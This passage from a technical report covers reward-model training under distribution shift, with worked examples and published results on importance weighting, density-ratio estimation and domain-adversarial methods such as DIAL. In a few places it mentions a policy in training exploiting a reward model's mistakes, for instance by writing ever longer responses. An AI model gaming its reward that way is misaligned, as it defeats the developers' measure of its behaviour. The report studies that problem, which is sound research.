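$$c(x) = \frac{n_V\,p_V(x)}{n_V\,p_V(x) + n_L\,p_L(x)}$$

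Dividing $c$ by $1-c$ gives the odds, in which the denominator cancels. What remains is $n_V\,p_V(x) / n_L\,p_L(x)$, so the importance weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_V(x)}{p_L(x)} = \frac{n_L}{n_V}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

With 2,000 labelled and 10,000 visited images, an image with $c = 0.9$ has odds of 9 and a weight of 1.8. An image equally typical of both sets has $c = 0.83$, odds of 5 and a weight of 1. Omitting the correction for sample size would multiply every weight by five. This would not change which reward model fits best, but it would matter if the developer capped the weights.

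Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that classifier estimates have no upper bound, since $c$ can approach 1. They add that the theory behind these estimates usually assumes the true ratio has a simple parametric form, which is a strong assumption for camera images.

### Fitting the weights directly

Three older methods skip the classifier.

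Kernel mean matching chooses a weight $w_i$ for each labelled state $x_i$ so as to minimise

$$\left\| \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_V}\sum_j \phi(x'_j) \right\|^2$$

where the $x'_j$ are the visited states and $\phi$ turns a state into a list of features. If the only feature were the height of the gripper, averaging 10 cm in the labelled images and 14 cm in the visited ones, any weights that brought the labelled average up to 14 cm would do. A kernel, which is a measure of similarity between states, supplies a very long list of features, and the weights have to match all of their averages at once.

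KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) fits a function $r(x)$ so that $r\,p_L$ approximates $p_V$, by minimising the KL divergence from $p_V$ to $r\,p_L$. Only the term $-\mathbb{E}_V[\log r]$ depends on $r$, so KLIEP maximises the average log-weight of the visited states while holding the average weight of the labelled states at one. Without that constraint, $r$ could grow without bound.

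Least-squares fitting (LSIF) minimises $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_L[(r-w)^2]$, the squared error of the weights on labelled states. This looks impossible because $w$ is unknown. But the weighting identity gives $\mathbb{E}_L[r\,w] = \mathbb{E}_V[r]$, so expanding the square leaves

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_L[r^2] - \mathbb{E}_V[r] + \text{constant}$$

and the developer can estimate both averages from samples. A miss of ten costs the same in this objective whether the true weight is 20 or 100, whereas under KLIEP it costs roughly five times as much at 20 as at 100.

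*Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) reports that these methods work well with linear models but much less well in deep learning. It describes a remedy from 2020, dynamic importance weighting, in which a deep network predicts the weights, and training alternates between estimating them and fitting the weighted model.

### Whole trajectories and single states

A robot's data come as trajectories, so the obvious unit for the developer to weight is the whole run. If the operator and the policy control the same arm in the same surroundings, the dynamics terms cancel, and a run's weight is the product of the action-probability ratios at each step. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) review how such products behave. When the step ratios $r$ are independent and identically distributed, the second moment of the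 weight after $T$ steps is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]^T$, which grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Suppose a robot arm moves at each step to a position over either a left or a right bin. The operator chose left half the time and the policy chooses it 60% of the time, so a left move has a ratio of 1.2 and a right move 0.8. A run of 50 left moves has a weight of $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. Such a run is extremely rare, but the weights of ordinary runs also vary. The second moment is 1.04 for one step and 7.1 for 50 steps, so 1,000 labelled runs have an effective sample size of about 141 at 50 steps and less than one at 200.

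The weights can instead be computed for single images. Each image shows only which bin the arm is over, and the arm is over the left bin in 60% of the policy's images and 50% of the operator's. A left-bin image therefore has a weight of 1.2 and a right-bin image a weight of 0.8, however long the run lasts, and 1,000 labelled images have an effective sample size of 962.

State weights don't always stay this small. Suppose each move shifts the arm one centimetre along a rail. We can then work out the number of left moves from its position after 50 steps, so the weight of that position equals the weight of the run. At the far left end it is again 9,100. The reduction depends on how quickly the effect of earlier moves fades, which Chen and colleagues discuss as mixing time. State weights are enough for a success detector that judges one image at a time, because its loss is an average over images.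 A reward model that compares whole runs can't use them, because they ignore the order of the images in a run.

If the policy has already run, the classifier can estimate state weights from the images it collected. Sometimes running it is too dangerous or expensive, and the developer has only the operator's log of states, actions and next states. DualDICE and its relatives are made for this case. They rely on an identity that the correct weight $\zeta$ satisfies for every function $Q$ of states and actions:

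$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[\zeta(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\big)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $s_0$ a starting state, $\pi(s)$ the action the new policy would take, and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below one that makes later visits count less. Along a run of the new policy, the terms from successive steps cancel, leaving only the starting term. DICE methods fit $\zeta$ to make the two sides agree while training a second network, $Q$, to make them differ. The methods differ mainly in how they regularise this optimisation. For example, GenDICE handles undiscounted averages, and GradientDICE provably converges for linear models. Chen and colleagues stress that all of them still need the log to cover what the policy would do.

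### When the classifier is nearly perfect

If a state is a single number, labelled states follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and visited states follow the same distribution shifted to the right, then everything can be calculated exactly.

| Distance between means | Accuracy of the best classifier | True weight of a typical labelled state (at 0) | Effective sample from 10,000 labels |
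|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.61 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.14 | 183 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.011 | about 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0003 | under 1 |

Here, a classifier that distinguishes labelled from visited states with 93% accuracy implies that 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of about one. The weights must average one over the labelled distribution, so when nearly all labelled states have tiny weights, a few rare states must have very large ones, and the sample may contain none of them.

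Estimating the weights adds further problems. With equal numbers of labelled and visited samples, a classifier output of 0.99 means a weight of 99, and an output of 0.999 means a weight of 999. On a visited state, the training loss for these two outputs differs by only 0.009, so training does little to make the network distinguish them accurately. The classifier will also use any difference between the two sets, even an irrelevant one. If the camera prints the date in a corner of the image, the classifier can separate the sets perfectly by date, even though the arm succeeds and fails in the same ways in both.

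Telescoping estimators split one hard comparison into several easy ones. They place intermediate distributions $p_1, \dots, p_{m-1}$ between the labelled and visited states and multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{p_V}{p_L} = \frac{p_1}{p_L}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_1}\cdots\frac{p_V}{p_{m-1}}$$

In the last row of the table, adding intermediates at 1, 2 and 3 replaces one classifier at 98% accuracy with four at 69%, each trained on states that overlap substantially. Earlier versions of a policy in training can serve as intermediates if the developer kept the states they visited. The errors in the ratios multiply, so four ratios that are each 10% too high give a weight that is 46% too high. More importantly, telescoping improves only the estimate of the weights. The effective sample in the table is calculated from the true weights, so it stays under one even when those weights are known exactly.

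Liu and colleagues deal with weights that have no upper limit. They first estimate the relative weight $\phi$, which OCRM also used. Here $\alpha$ is the target's share of the mixture in the denominator (the reverse of OCRM's convention), so $\phi$ cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. They truncate the estimate slightly below that limit and then convert it back with $w = (1-\alpha)\phi/(1-\alpha\phi)$. The truncation is essential because the conversion greatly magnifies small errors near the limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a true weight of 99 becomes a relative weight of 1.98, and an error of 0.01 in either direction changes the converted weight to 66 or 199.

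Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting weights converge to the true ones, and that a kernel regression using them learns at a nearly optimal rate. For the roughest ratios the proof covers, the number of unlabelled states from each distribution must grow as the square of the number of labels. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labels would require a million unlabelled states from each distribution, or about 32,000 if the ratio is somewhat smoother. A robot that records video could supply that many, though consecutive frames are far from independent. The theorem also assumes that the regression model can represent the truth, and leaves open the misspecified case, where weights can help most according to Shimodaira's result.

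### From weight error to reward error

The estimated weights $\hat w$ affect the reward model through its training loss. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, separate the error in the weighted loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_V[\ell] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat w_i\,\ell_i = \mathbb{E}_L\big[(w-\hat w)\,\ell\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_L[\hat w\,\ell] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat w_i\,\ell_i\Big)$$

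The first part is a bias that more labels cannot remove. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks with more labels and grows with uneven weights. If the loss never exceeds 2 and the weights are off by 0.3 on average, the bias can reach 0.6, though it is often much smaller. When both sets of weights average one, the bias equals the covariance between the weight error and the loss, so errors scattered at random across easy and hard examples mostly cancel. The bias is larger when the errors are concentrated on examples that the reward model gets wrong.

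The straight-line reward model from the start of the report shows how errors in the weights affect the reward. Its labelled responses of 100, 200 and 300 words had true weights of 0.2, 1 and 5, and the weighted line fell by 0.36 points per 100 words. If the estimate for the longest responses is 2.5 instead of 5, the line falls by 0.25. If the developer caps all weights at 1, the line is flat and the reward model learns that length doesn't matter. With a cap below 1, the line slopes upwards and the policy goes back to writing longer and longer responses. A fairly large error in the weights can therefore leave the direction of the reward unchanged, but a larger one can reverse it.

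Enabe and Provasi try to limit both parts of the error while fitting the weights. They require the network's weights to average one and to reproduce chosen averages of the target data, and they penalize a large second moment. On real tabular data, their statistical guarantee failed in one recorded case, and how well it held on each data split varied with the size of the label shift, which no estimate made from inputs alone can correct.

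### One reward model for several candidate policies

The clearest test of estimated weights comes from advertising. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) studies ad ranking at Meta, where several new policies may compete for a few slots in live trials. A reward model trained on logged impressions (a user paired with the ad they saw) predicts the chance of a click. Meta can then run each candidate policy on past users, score the ads it would have chosen, and send the most promising policy to a live trial. The log doesn't record how likely each ad was to appear, because auctions, filters and business rules affect the choice after ranking.

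The method trains one classifier to predict which policy, the logging policy or one of $N$ candidates, produced an impression. If the training data contains equally many impressions from each policy, the weight for candidate $j$ is the classifier's probability of $j$ divided by its probability of the logging policy. Averaging these weights over the candidates gives each impression a single weight for a mixture of all the candidates. For example, if the classifier gives the logging policy 0.2, candidate A 0.6 and candidate B 0.2, the weights are 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for the mixture. One reward model can then be used for every candidate. The classifier and the reward model train on different impressions, which prevents the classifier from memorising the examples it weights.

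The simulator had 10,000 users and 1,000 ads, with up to six candidates per trial. The candidates' true values ranged from 5% below to 20% above the logging policy's. Each of the 350 trials used 70,000 logged impressions, of which 20,000 trained the classifier and 20,000 the reward model. Both were small networks with 64 hidden units. Malmir and colleagues varied the overlap by setting a target for the effective sample size as a share of the full sample. The table gives the share of trials in which each method picked the best candidate, followed by its average percentage error in the candidates' values.

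| Method | Low overlap (below 0.4) | Medium (0.4–0.7) | High (0.7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted reward model | 67%, 7.20 | 87%, 2.58 | 96%, 1.59 |
| Mixture-weighted reward model | 81%, 2.65 | 91%, 1.94 | 98%, 1.86 |
| Separate weighted model per candidate | 75%, 3.61 | 83%, 2.80 | 90%, 2.32 |
| Unweighted, with correction | 82%, 2.64 | 93%, 0.70 | 100%, 0.30 |
| Mixture-weighted, with correction | 90%, 1.71 | 95%, 0.43 | 99%, 0.21 |

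This experiment has the control that OCRM lacked, unweighted reward models with the same data, architecture and training as the weighted ones. Weighting cut the error by almost two thirds at low overlap but raised it from 1.59 to 1.86 at high overlap, as expected when there is little bias to remove and weighting still adds variance. Separate models did worse than the shared one throughout, probably because weights for a single candidate are more uneven than weights for a mixture.

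The correction in the last two rows, known as doubly robust estimation, applies the weights a second time. For each candidate, it takes a weighted average of the reward model's errors on logged impressions and adds it to the prediction. At low overlap, correcting an unweighted model did about as well as training a weighted one, and doing both did better than either. However, the correction improves only the estimate of a policy's average value, not the scores of individual ads, which a policy in training would learn from.

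Varying the cap on the weights between 10 and 100 made little difference. A cap of 1, which removes all upweighting, performed much like no weighting at low overlap and gave the smallest errors at high overlap.

Malmir and colleagues also weakened the classifier on purpose by hiding some of the ads' features from it. The weighted model's error rose from 2.16% with all three features to 2.52%, 3.09% and 3.43% as they hid one, two and three, while the estimated effective sample size rose from 59% to 100% of the full sample. This happens because a classifier that cannot distinguish the policies gives every impression the same weight, which looks like perfect overlap. A high effective sample size is therefore evidence of good overlap only when the classifier has the features on which the policies differ. Even with all three features, the classifier's weights had a rank correlation of only 0.47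 with the true ones, but they still helped.

That is much better than the paper's theory guarantees. Its bound on the error in a candidate's value includes the square root of the average weight error, multiplied by a large factor. With six candidates and the paper's settings for log loss, an average weight error of 0.012 is enough to make the bound larger than 1, the largest possible reward. Another term, which no amount of logged data removes, covers impressions for which the classifier gives the logging policy a probability below 0.1. These made up 43% of a candidate's impressions at low overlap and 12% at high overlap.

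On Meta's live traffic the benefit was smaller. Meta ran the logging policy and five candidates in a real trial, so their true click rates were known. The weighted reward model picked the best candidate in 20 of 50 random subsamples of the data and the unweighted one in 18, while guessing would average 10. Weighting reduced the model's error in value from 14.1% to 11.6%, but both versions with the correction had errors of about 2%. The two leading candidates were so close that their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples, and Malmir and colleagues conclude that only a live test could separate them.

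These conditions favour weighting. The simulated reward is a sum of 400 bumps, which a network of 64 units can only approximate. Even the lowest overlap target kept a quarter of the effective sample, whereas reweighting language-model pairs towards a best-of-10 policy keeps less than 4%. The study also chooses among finished policies and trains none, so it involves no training that could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

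### Weighting for a change of users

The target can also be a deployment setting, as when a company trains a chatbot on one group's preferences and deploys it to another. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to this situation. The method, IW-DPO, needs a large training set and a much smaller validation set of labelled pairs from the deployment setting. It weights each training example by the ratio of the deployment density to the training density, where each density is joint over the prompt, both responses and the preference label. Because the label is included, the method can handle a change in preferences as well as a change in prompts, provided the training set contains some examples of the new kind.

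A classifier on raw text would probably separate the training and validation sets too well. IW-DPO reduces each example to one or two numbers computed from the current policy and compares the sets on those numbers. One version uses the example's DPO loss. The other uses the implicit rewards of the two responses, each being $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. All examples with the same numbers get the same weight, which is the average of their true weights. This keeps the variance down and still gives the right average loss for the current policy, but it doesn't generally give the right gradient, because two unrelated examples can have the same loss and different gradients.

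Lodkaew and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with a training set that mixed relevant and irrelevant examples. In the first, some helpful responses were harmful and others harmless, and the deployed model had to be both helpful and harmless. In the second, American and Indian annotators supplied the labels, and the target was Indian preferences. The third mixed science-fiction prompts with science prompts, and the target was science. Across the scenarios, IW-DPO raised the win rate by about 4% over plain DPO. The gains were larger for harmlessness and science than for culture, where the shift was in the labels themselves. Performance fell as the shift became more severe. The choice of density-ratio estimator made little difference, so choosing among the estimators described above may matter less than choosing what information to give them.

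Zhu et al. (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts*, also use classifiers to score how well each training example matches the target distribution. But they put less trust in these estimates, and minimise the worst-case loss over the regions most relevant to the target distribution.

### Keeping the weights current

In IW-DPO the deployment distribution stays fixed, but the numbers representing each example change whenever the policy does, so the weights are recomputed throughout training. The weights for a reward model used to train a policy need recomputing for a more basic reason, because the target distribution itself changes as the policy does.

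In the one-dimensional example, if training moves the average visited state from 1 to 2, a labelled state at 2 should go from counting about 7 times as much as one at 0 to about 55 times as much. A reward model that keeps the old weights is fitted to be accurate on the states the policy used to visit. The developer therefore has to collect fresh visits, refit the classifier and retrain the reward model periodically. Keeping old visits in the pool would produce weights suited to a mixture of past and present policies. That might be sensible if the policy tends to return to old behaviour, but it corrects less for the current policy. Refitting the classifier takes little effort because visits need no labels. However, the same move reduces the effective sample from 10,000 labels from 3,679 to 183, and updating the weights does not slow that loss.

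## Aligning labelled and unlabelled domains with an adversarial critic

If a reward model is trained on labelled English pairs but has to score Korean answers, reweighting the English pairs cannot supply Korean ones. Domain-adversarial training is meant for this situation, and it makes features of the source domain (English) and the target domain (Korean) hard to tell apart.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) applied the idea to language-model rewards in a method called DIAL. On average across nine tests of transfer between languages, DIAL did as well as training on target labels, but it closed less than a fifth of the gap in a transfer from short texts to whole essays. The method's theory is also weaker than it looks, because the reward model can rank target responses backwards even when source and target features match perfectly.

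### Reversing a gradient

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the basic technique, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, gave a fuller account. The network has three parts. A feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$ turns an input into a list of numbers, a label predictor ($\theta_y$) predicts the label from those numbers, and a domain classifier ($\theta_d$) predicts whether they came from the source or the target. Let $L_y$ be the label loss on source examples and $L_d$ the domain classifier's loss on both sets. A training step of size $\mu$ makes three changes:

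$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}$$

The third update improves the domain classifier, while the minus sign in the first update moves the features in the direction that makes the classifier worse. Suppose that strengthening some feature would lower the label loss at a rate of 3 and the domain loss at a rate of 5, because the feature helps to predict both the label and the language. The net gradient is $-3 + 5\lambda$, so training strengthens the feature if $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and suppresses it if $\lambda$ is above 0.6.

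Standard training software adds gradients from different losses and has no provision for subtracting one. A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier solves this by passing the features forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation. In a toy test, Ganin and colleagues labelled 300 points that formed two interlocking crescents, and used a similar set rotated by 35 degrees as the unlabelled target. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while an adversarial network of the same size classified them all correctly.

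### From a domain classifier to a critic

This scheme can stall when the domains start far apart, as two languages do, because a near-perfect domain classifier causes trouble here as it did for importance weights. If the classifier gives the correct domain a probability of 0.999, the gradient at its output is only 0.001, so the feature extractor gets almost no information about how to make the domains more alike.

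Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced the domain classifier with a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the source features to turn their distribution into the target's. It also equals

$$W_1 = \sup_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[f(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[f(z)]$$

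where $z$ is a feature vector and $f$ ranges over all functions whose slope never exceeds one. The critic is a network trained to be the best such $f$. If all source features sit at 0 on a line and all target features at 5, the distance is 5, and moving the target features to 4 reduces it to 4. A domain classifier would separate the two sets perfectly in both cases, so its loss would not reflect the improvement.

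On twelve transfers between types of Amazon product review, Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 77.8% with source labels alone, 80.7% with a domain classifier and 82.4% with the critic. On twelve transfers between image collections, the averages were 85.4%, 87.7% and 92.7%. Simpler methods that match summary statistics of the features without an adversary came within one percentage point of the critic on both benchmarks (82.2% and 92.0%). Shen and colleagues reported each method's best result from a grid search over its settings, but a developer without target labels could not choose settings that way.

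### How DIAL trains a reward model

DIAL starts from Gemma-2b, an open Google language model with about two billion parameters. Wu and Choudhury remove the last layer, which chooses the next token, and keep the embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that represents a prompt and a response. Two heads read this embedding. The reward head is a single linear layer that outputs the reward $r$. The critic head is a small network, with layers of 256 and 128 units, that outputs a number $d$. Training makes the critic maximise

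$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d]}_{L_{\text{wd}}} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{gp}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla d\rVert - 1)^2\big]$$

The second term is a gradient penalty, which keeps the critic's slope close to one at the source and target embeddings and at random points between them. Without it, the critic could inflate $L_{\text{wd}}$ by making its outputs larger, and the result would no longer estimate a distance. The reward head uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on source pairs.

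Each training iteration alternates between the two objectives:

1. Draw labelled source pairs and unlabelled target responses, typically four examples of each, and compute their embeddings.
2. Hold the language model fixed and update the critic three times to increase its objective.
3. Hold the critic fixed and update the language model to reduce $L_{\text{wd}}$, which draws the two sets of embeddings together.
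4. Update the language model and the reward head to reduce the preference loss on the source pairs.

The domain term has a weight of 0.01, and the gradient penalty has a weight of 1. The critic receives both responses from every source pair, without the label showing which one won. After training, the developer discards the critic and uses only the reward head.

### Four transfers

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a reward model trained only on source labels and with one trained on target labels. They also compared it with two baselines that add next-token training to the source-only model, one on the preferred source responses and the other on the unlabelled target text. In the table, the figures for the first transfer are averages over topics and languages, and those for the second are averages over topics. The last column gives DIAL's gain over the source-only model as a share of the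 target-label model's gain over it.

| Transfer | Source labels only | Better of the two text-training baselines | DIAL | Target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62.1% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% | all |
| Formal to noisy text (accuracy) | 67.1% | 65.3% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 57% |
| 10 labelled examples to the full set (accuracy) | 84.5% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 49% |
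| Short fragments to long essays (Pearson correlation) | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 18% |
| Short fragments to long essays (Spearman correlation) | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 14% |

The language test used Reddit questions about law, science and everyday explanations, with 13,000 to 20,000 training pairs per topic and 1,000 test pairs. DIAL beat the source-only model in eight of the nine combinations of topic and language. Accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain, but the average gain of four points is probably real.

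Whether this task needs DIAL is less clear. Wu and Choudhury made the target data by machine-translating the English pairs, and a translated pair can keep its label. The model in the "target labels" column is trained on those same translated pairs, so its labels required no new annotation. Training on the English and translated pairs together reached 67.9%, better than DIAL. The method would be more useful where the target text has no labelled counterpart, but this experiment does not test that case.

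The test on noisy text has a similar design. The original Reddit posts were the target domain, and a larger Gemma model rewrote them in formal language to create the source domain. In both tests, the two domains contain the same questions and answers in different wording, which is close to the easiest case for alignment.

The third transfer involves no shift. Wu and Choudhury drew ten labelled examples from a dataset of safe and unsafe answers and used 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset as the target. The source-only model overfit the ten examples, while DIAL used the unlabelled responses to find the natural clusters. The benefit depended on which ten examples they drew. Accuracy rose by 10 and 9 points on two of the three draws, but by 3 points on the third, where DIAL's standard error was 4.

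The essay test is the hardest and probably the most relevant to cases where labelling is expensive. The source data were argument fragments of roughly 10 to 100 words and the target data were student essays of 200 to 600 words, both with human scores. DIAL's Pearson correlation was 0.577, barely above the 0.567 of both text-training baselines, whose standard deviations over three seeds were about 0.02. On Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the essays, the baseline trained on preferred source responses scored highest, even though it used no target data. So there is little evidence here that aligning the domains did more than regularise the model, and 15,000 labelled essays would have helped far more than either alignment or regularisation.

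To keep DIAL's training stable, Wu and Choudhury added weight decay for the noisy text and lowered the learning rate for the ten-example test. In another test, on Korean legal questions with a fixed total amount of data, accuracy peaked when about 40% was unlabelled target text and 60% labelled source text.

### Rules that fit only the source

Wu and Choudhury also deliberately built a task in which a wrong rule can fit the labelled data. Each prompt lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and asks which does not fit. If all the labelled lists consist of four fruits and one other food, "choose whatever is not a fruit" scores perfectly, as does the intended rule. On lists of four snacks and one other food, the wrong rule should do worse than guessing. A quarter of the odd items are fruits, which the rule never chooses. In the other lists, none of the five foods is a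 fruit, so the rule can only pick at random. Its expected accuracy is therefore 15%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The source-only model trained on fruit lists got 9% on snacks, and DIAL got 46%. Over all 20 combinations of source and target category, the average rose from 32% to 56%, and every combination improved, though DIAL still chose the wrong item in 44% of cases. Alignment helps because it suppresses the feature that distinguishes fruits from other foods but keeps the feature for "does not match the rest of the list". Fruits make up 80% of the answers in the source lists but only 5% in the snack lists, so the fruit feature lets the critic separate the domains. The mismatch feature is present in one answer out of five in both domains, so it doesn't help the critic.

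In the paper's limitations section, Wu and Choudhury point out that DIAL could align the embeddings and still learn the wrong rule, "not fruit", if every source list has fruits with one odd vegetable and every target list has vegetables with one odd fruit. If each pair compares the odd item with one ordinary item, half the responses in each domain are fruits and half are vegetables, so the fruit feature has the same distribution in both. The critic then finds no difference, and the reward model ranks every source pair correctly and every target pair wrongly. If the data instead included all five answers from each list, fruits would be 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and the critic could detect the mismatch. Wu and Choudhury suggest more varied target data, which would help for the same reason.

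### What the bounds assume

The usual justification for matching features comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound on the target error of a classifier $h$ is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

The first term is the source error. The second measures how much the two domains' distributions differ, as measured by classifiers of the chosen type, and a developer can estimate it from unlabelled data. The third, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest combined error on both domains that any single classifier of that type can achieve. Measuring it requires target labels.

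Ben-David and colleagues took the features as given, so $\lambda^*$ was a fixed property of the problem, but adversarial training changes the features. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, object that it reduces the first two terms and may increase the third, $\lambda^*$, without anyone noticing. In the fruit and vegetable example, a classifier that sees the whole list can be right in both domains, so $\lambda^*$ starts at zero. Once the embedding retains only "fruit or vegetable", any classifier that is right on the source is wrong on the target, and $\lambda^*$ is 1.

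*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case of this kind on the number line. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and one simple rule labels both correctly. Shifting each set onto the interval from 0 to 1 matches the features perfectly but puts opposite labels on the same points, so every classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 100%.

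DIAL comes with its own theorem, which has no third term:

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

Here $K$ is the maximum rate at which the reward changes with distance between inputs, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the distributions of prompts and responses. The error is the average of $\sigma(r_{\text{loser}} - r_{\text{winner}})$, which is near zero when the reward model scores the winner far above the loser. The theorem assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains, which excludes concept shift.

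This bound uses the distance between the inputs themselves, and training cannot change how far Korean text is from English text. DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings, so the theorem does not explain why DIAL should help. A version of the theorem for embeddings would require the true reward to depend only on the embedding, and in the same way for both domains, but the fruit example violates this condition.

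A single true reward is also not enough for the bound to hold as stated. Suppose responses lie on a line. The source pair is at 0 and 1, and the response at 1 is better. The target pair is at 0.01 and 1.01, and the response at 0.01 is better, as can happen when adding the word "not" reverses an answer's meaning. One true reward can be consistent with both preferences. The reward model $r(z) = 10z$ has a source error of 0.00005 and a target error of 0.99995, but the bound limits the target error to 0.05. The proof assumes the loss changes gradually with the responses, although a small change in them can swap the winner and the loser. Shen and colleagues also assumed a single labelling rule for both domains, and their version of the bound keeps the third term.

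### When the shares of good responses differ

Matching the features forces errors whenever good responses are more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose that 50% of source responses and 80% of target responses are good, that training has matched the distributions of their embeddings exactly, and that the reward model separates good from bad source responses without error. Half of the source embeddings then lie on the "good" side of the model's boundary. Since the target embeddings have the same distribution, only half of them lie on that side too, even though 80% of target responses are good.

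Of 1,000 target responses, 800 are good but only 500 are on the good side, so at least 300 good responses are scored as bad. Wu and colleagues proved that, with matched features and no source error, the target error is at least the difference between the source and target shares of good responses, which is 30% here. The error can be as high as 70% if all 200 bad responses are on the good side. If a reward model gives one score to each side and breaks ties at random, it correctly ranks between 19% and 81% of good–bad target pairs.

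Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that also covers imperfect matching and source errors:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

The bound applies when the labels $Y$ are at least as far apart across the two domains as the features $Z$. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\text{JS}}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Label shares of 50% and 80% are 0.27 apart, so if the features match perfectly, the two error rates must add up to at least 3.7 percentage points. If training leaves the features at least 0.27 apart, the bound imposes no limit.

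The 3.7-point figure is very loose. With matched features, any classifier labels the same share of responses good in both domains, and its error in each domain is at least the difference between that share and the true share there. The two errors therefore add up to at least 30 points. For example, a classifier that labels 65% of responses good is wrong at least 15% of the time in each domain.

Zhao and colleagues saw the effect when they trained digit classifiers to transfer between datasets with different shares of each digit. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept improving. Stopping at the peak would avoid the loss, but finding the peak requires target labels because source accuracy doesn't show when target accuracy starts to fall. For the same reason, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models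 separately on held-out source preferences and target preferences.

There are several ways to weaken the matching. Wu and colleagues only require that no region of feature space be more than $1+\beta$ times as common in the target as in the source. In the example, $\beta = 0.6$ is enough to allow a perfect classifier, since good responses are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common in the target. They add that training is not guaranteed to find it. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimate each class's share of the target from the classifier's predictions and its known errors on the source, then match the target features to those of a reweighted source. In the example, each good source response would count 1.6 times and each bad one 0.4 times. They report large gains over standard adversarial methods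 when the class shares differ greatly between source and target.

*Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues, 2021) gives the critic one output per class, so that good responses are matched with good ones and bad with bad. For unlabelled examples, the classifier's own predictions must serve as labels. If the classifier has learned "not fruit" and the roles are reversed in the target domain, those predictions are wrong and the matching reinforces them.

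DIAL uses none of these remedies, but they were hardly necessary for its tests on Reddit answers and safety data. Each example in those datasets is a pair with one preferred response, so if both responses enter training, preferred responses make up half of each domain.

### Re-adapting the reward model during PPO

The shares may not stay equal when the target is a policy in training. Wu and Choudhury tested this use on XSTest, a set of borderline prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, such as a harmless question about how to "kill" a Python process. The policy was an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, trained with PPO on 227 prompts for 20 epochs. After each epoch, it wrote one response to every prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model using the original preference pairs as the source and the new responses as the unlabelled target. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a larger model,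 judged whether each response complied or refused, and the proportion of correct decisions served as the true reward.

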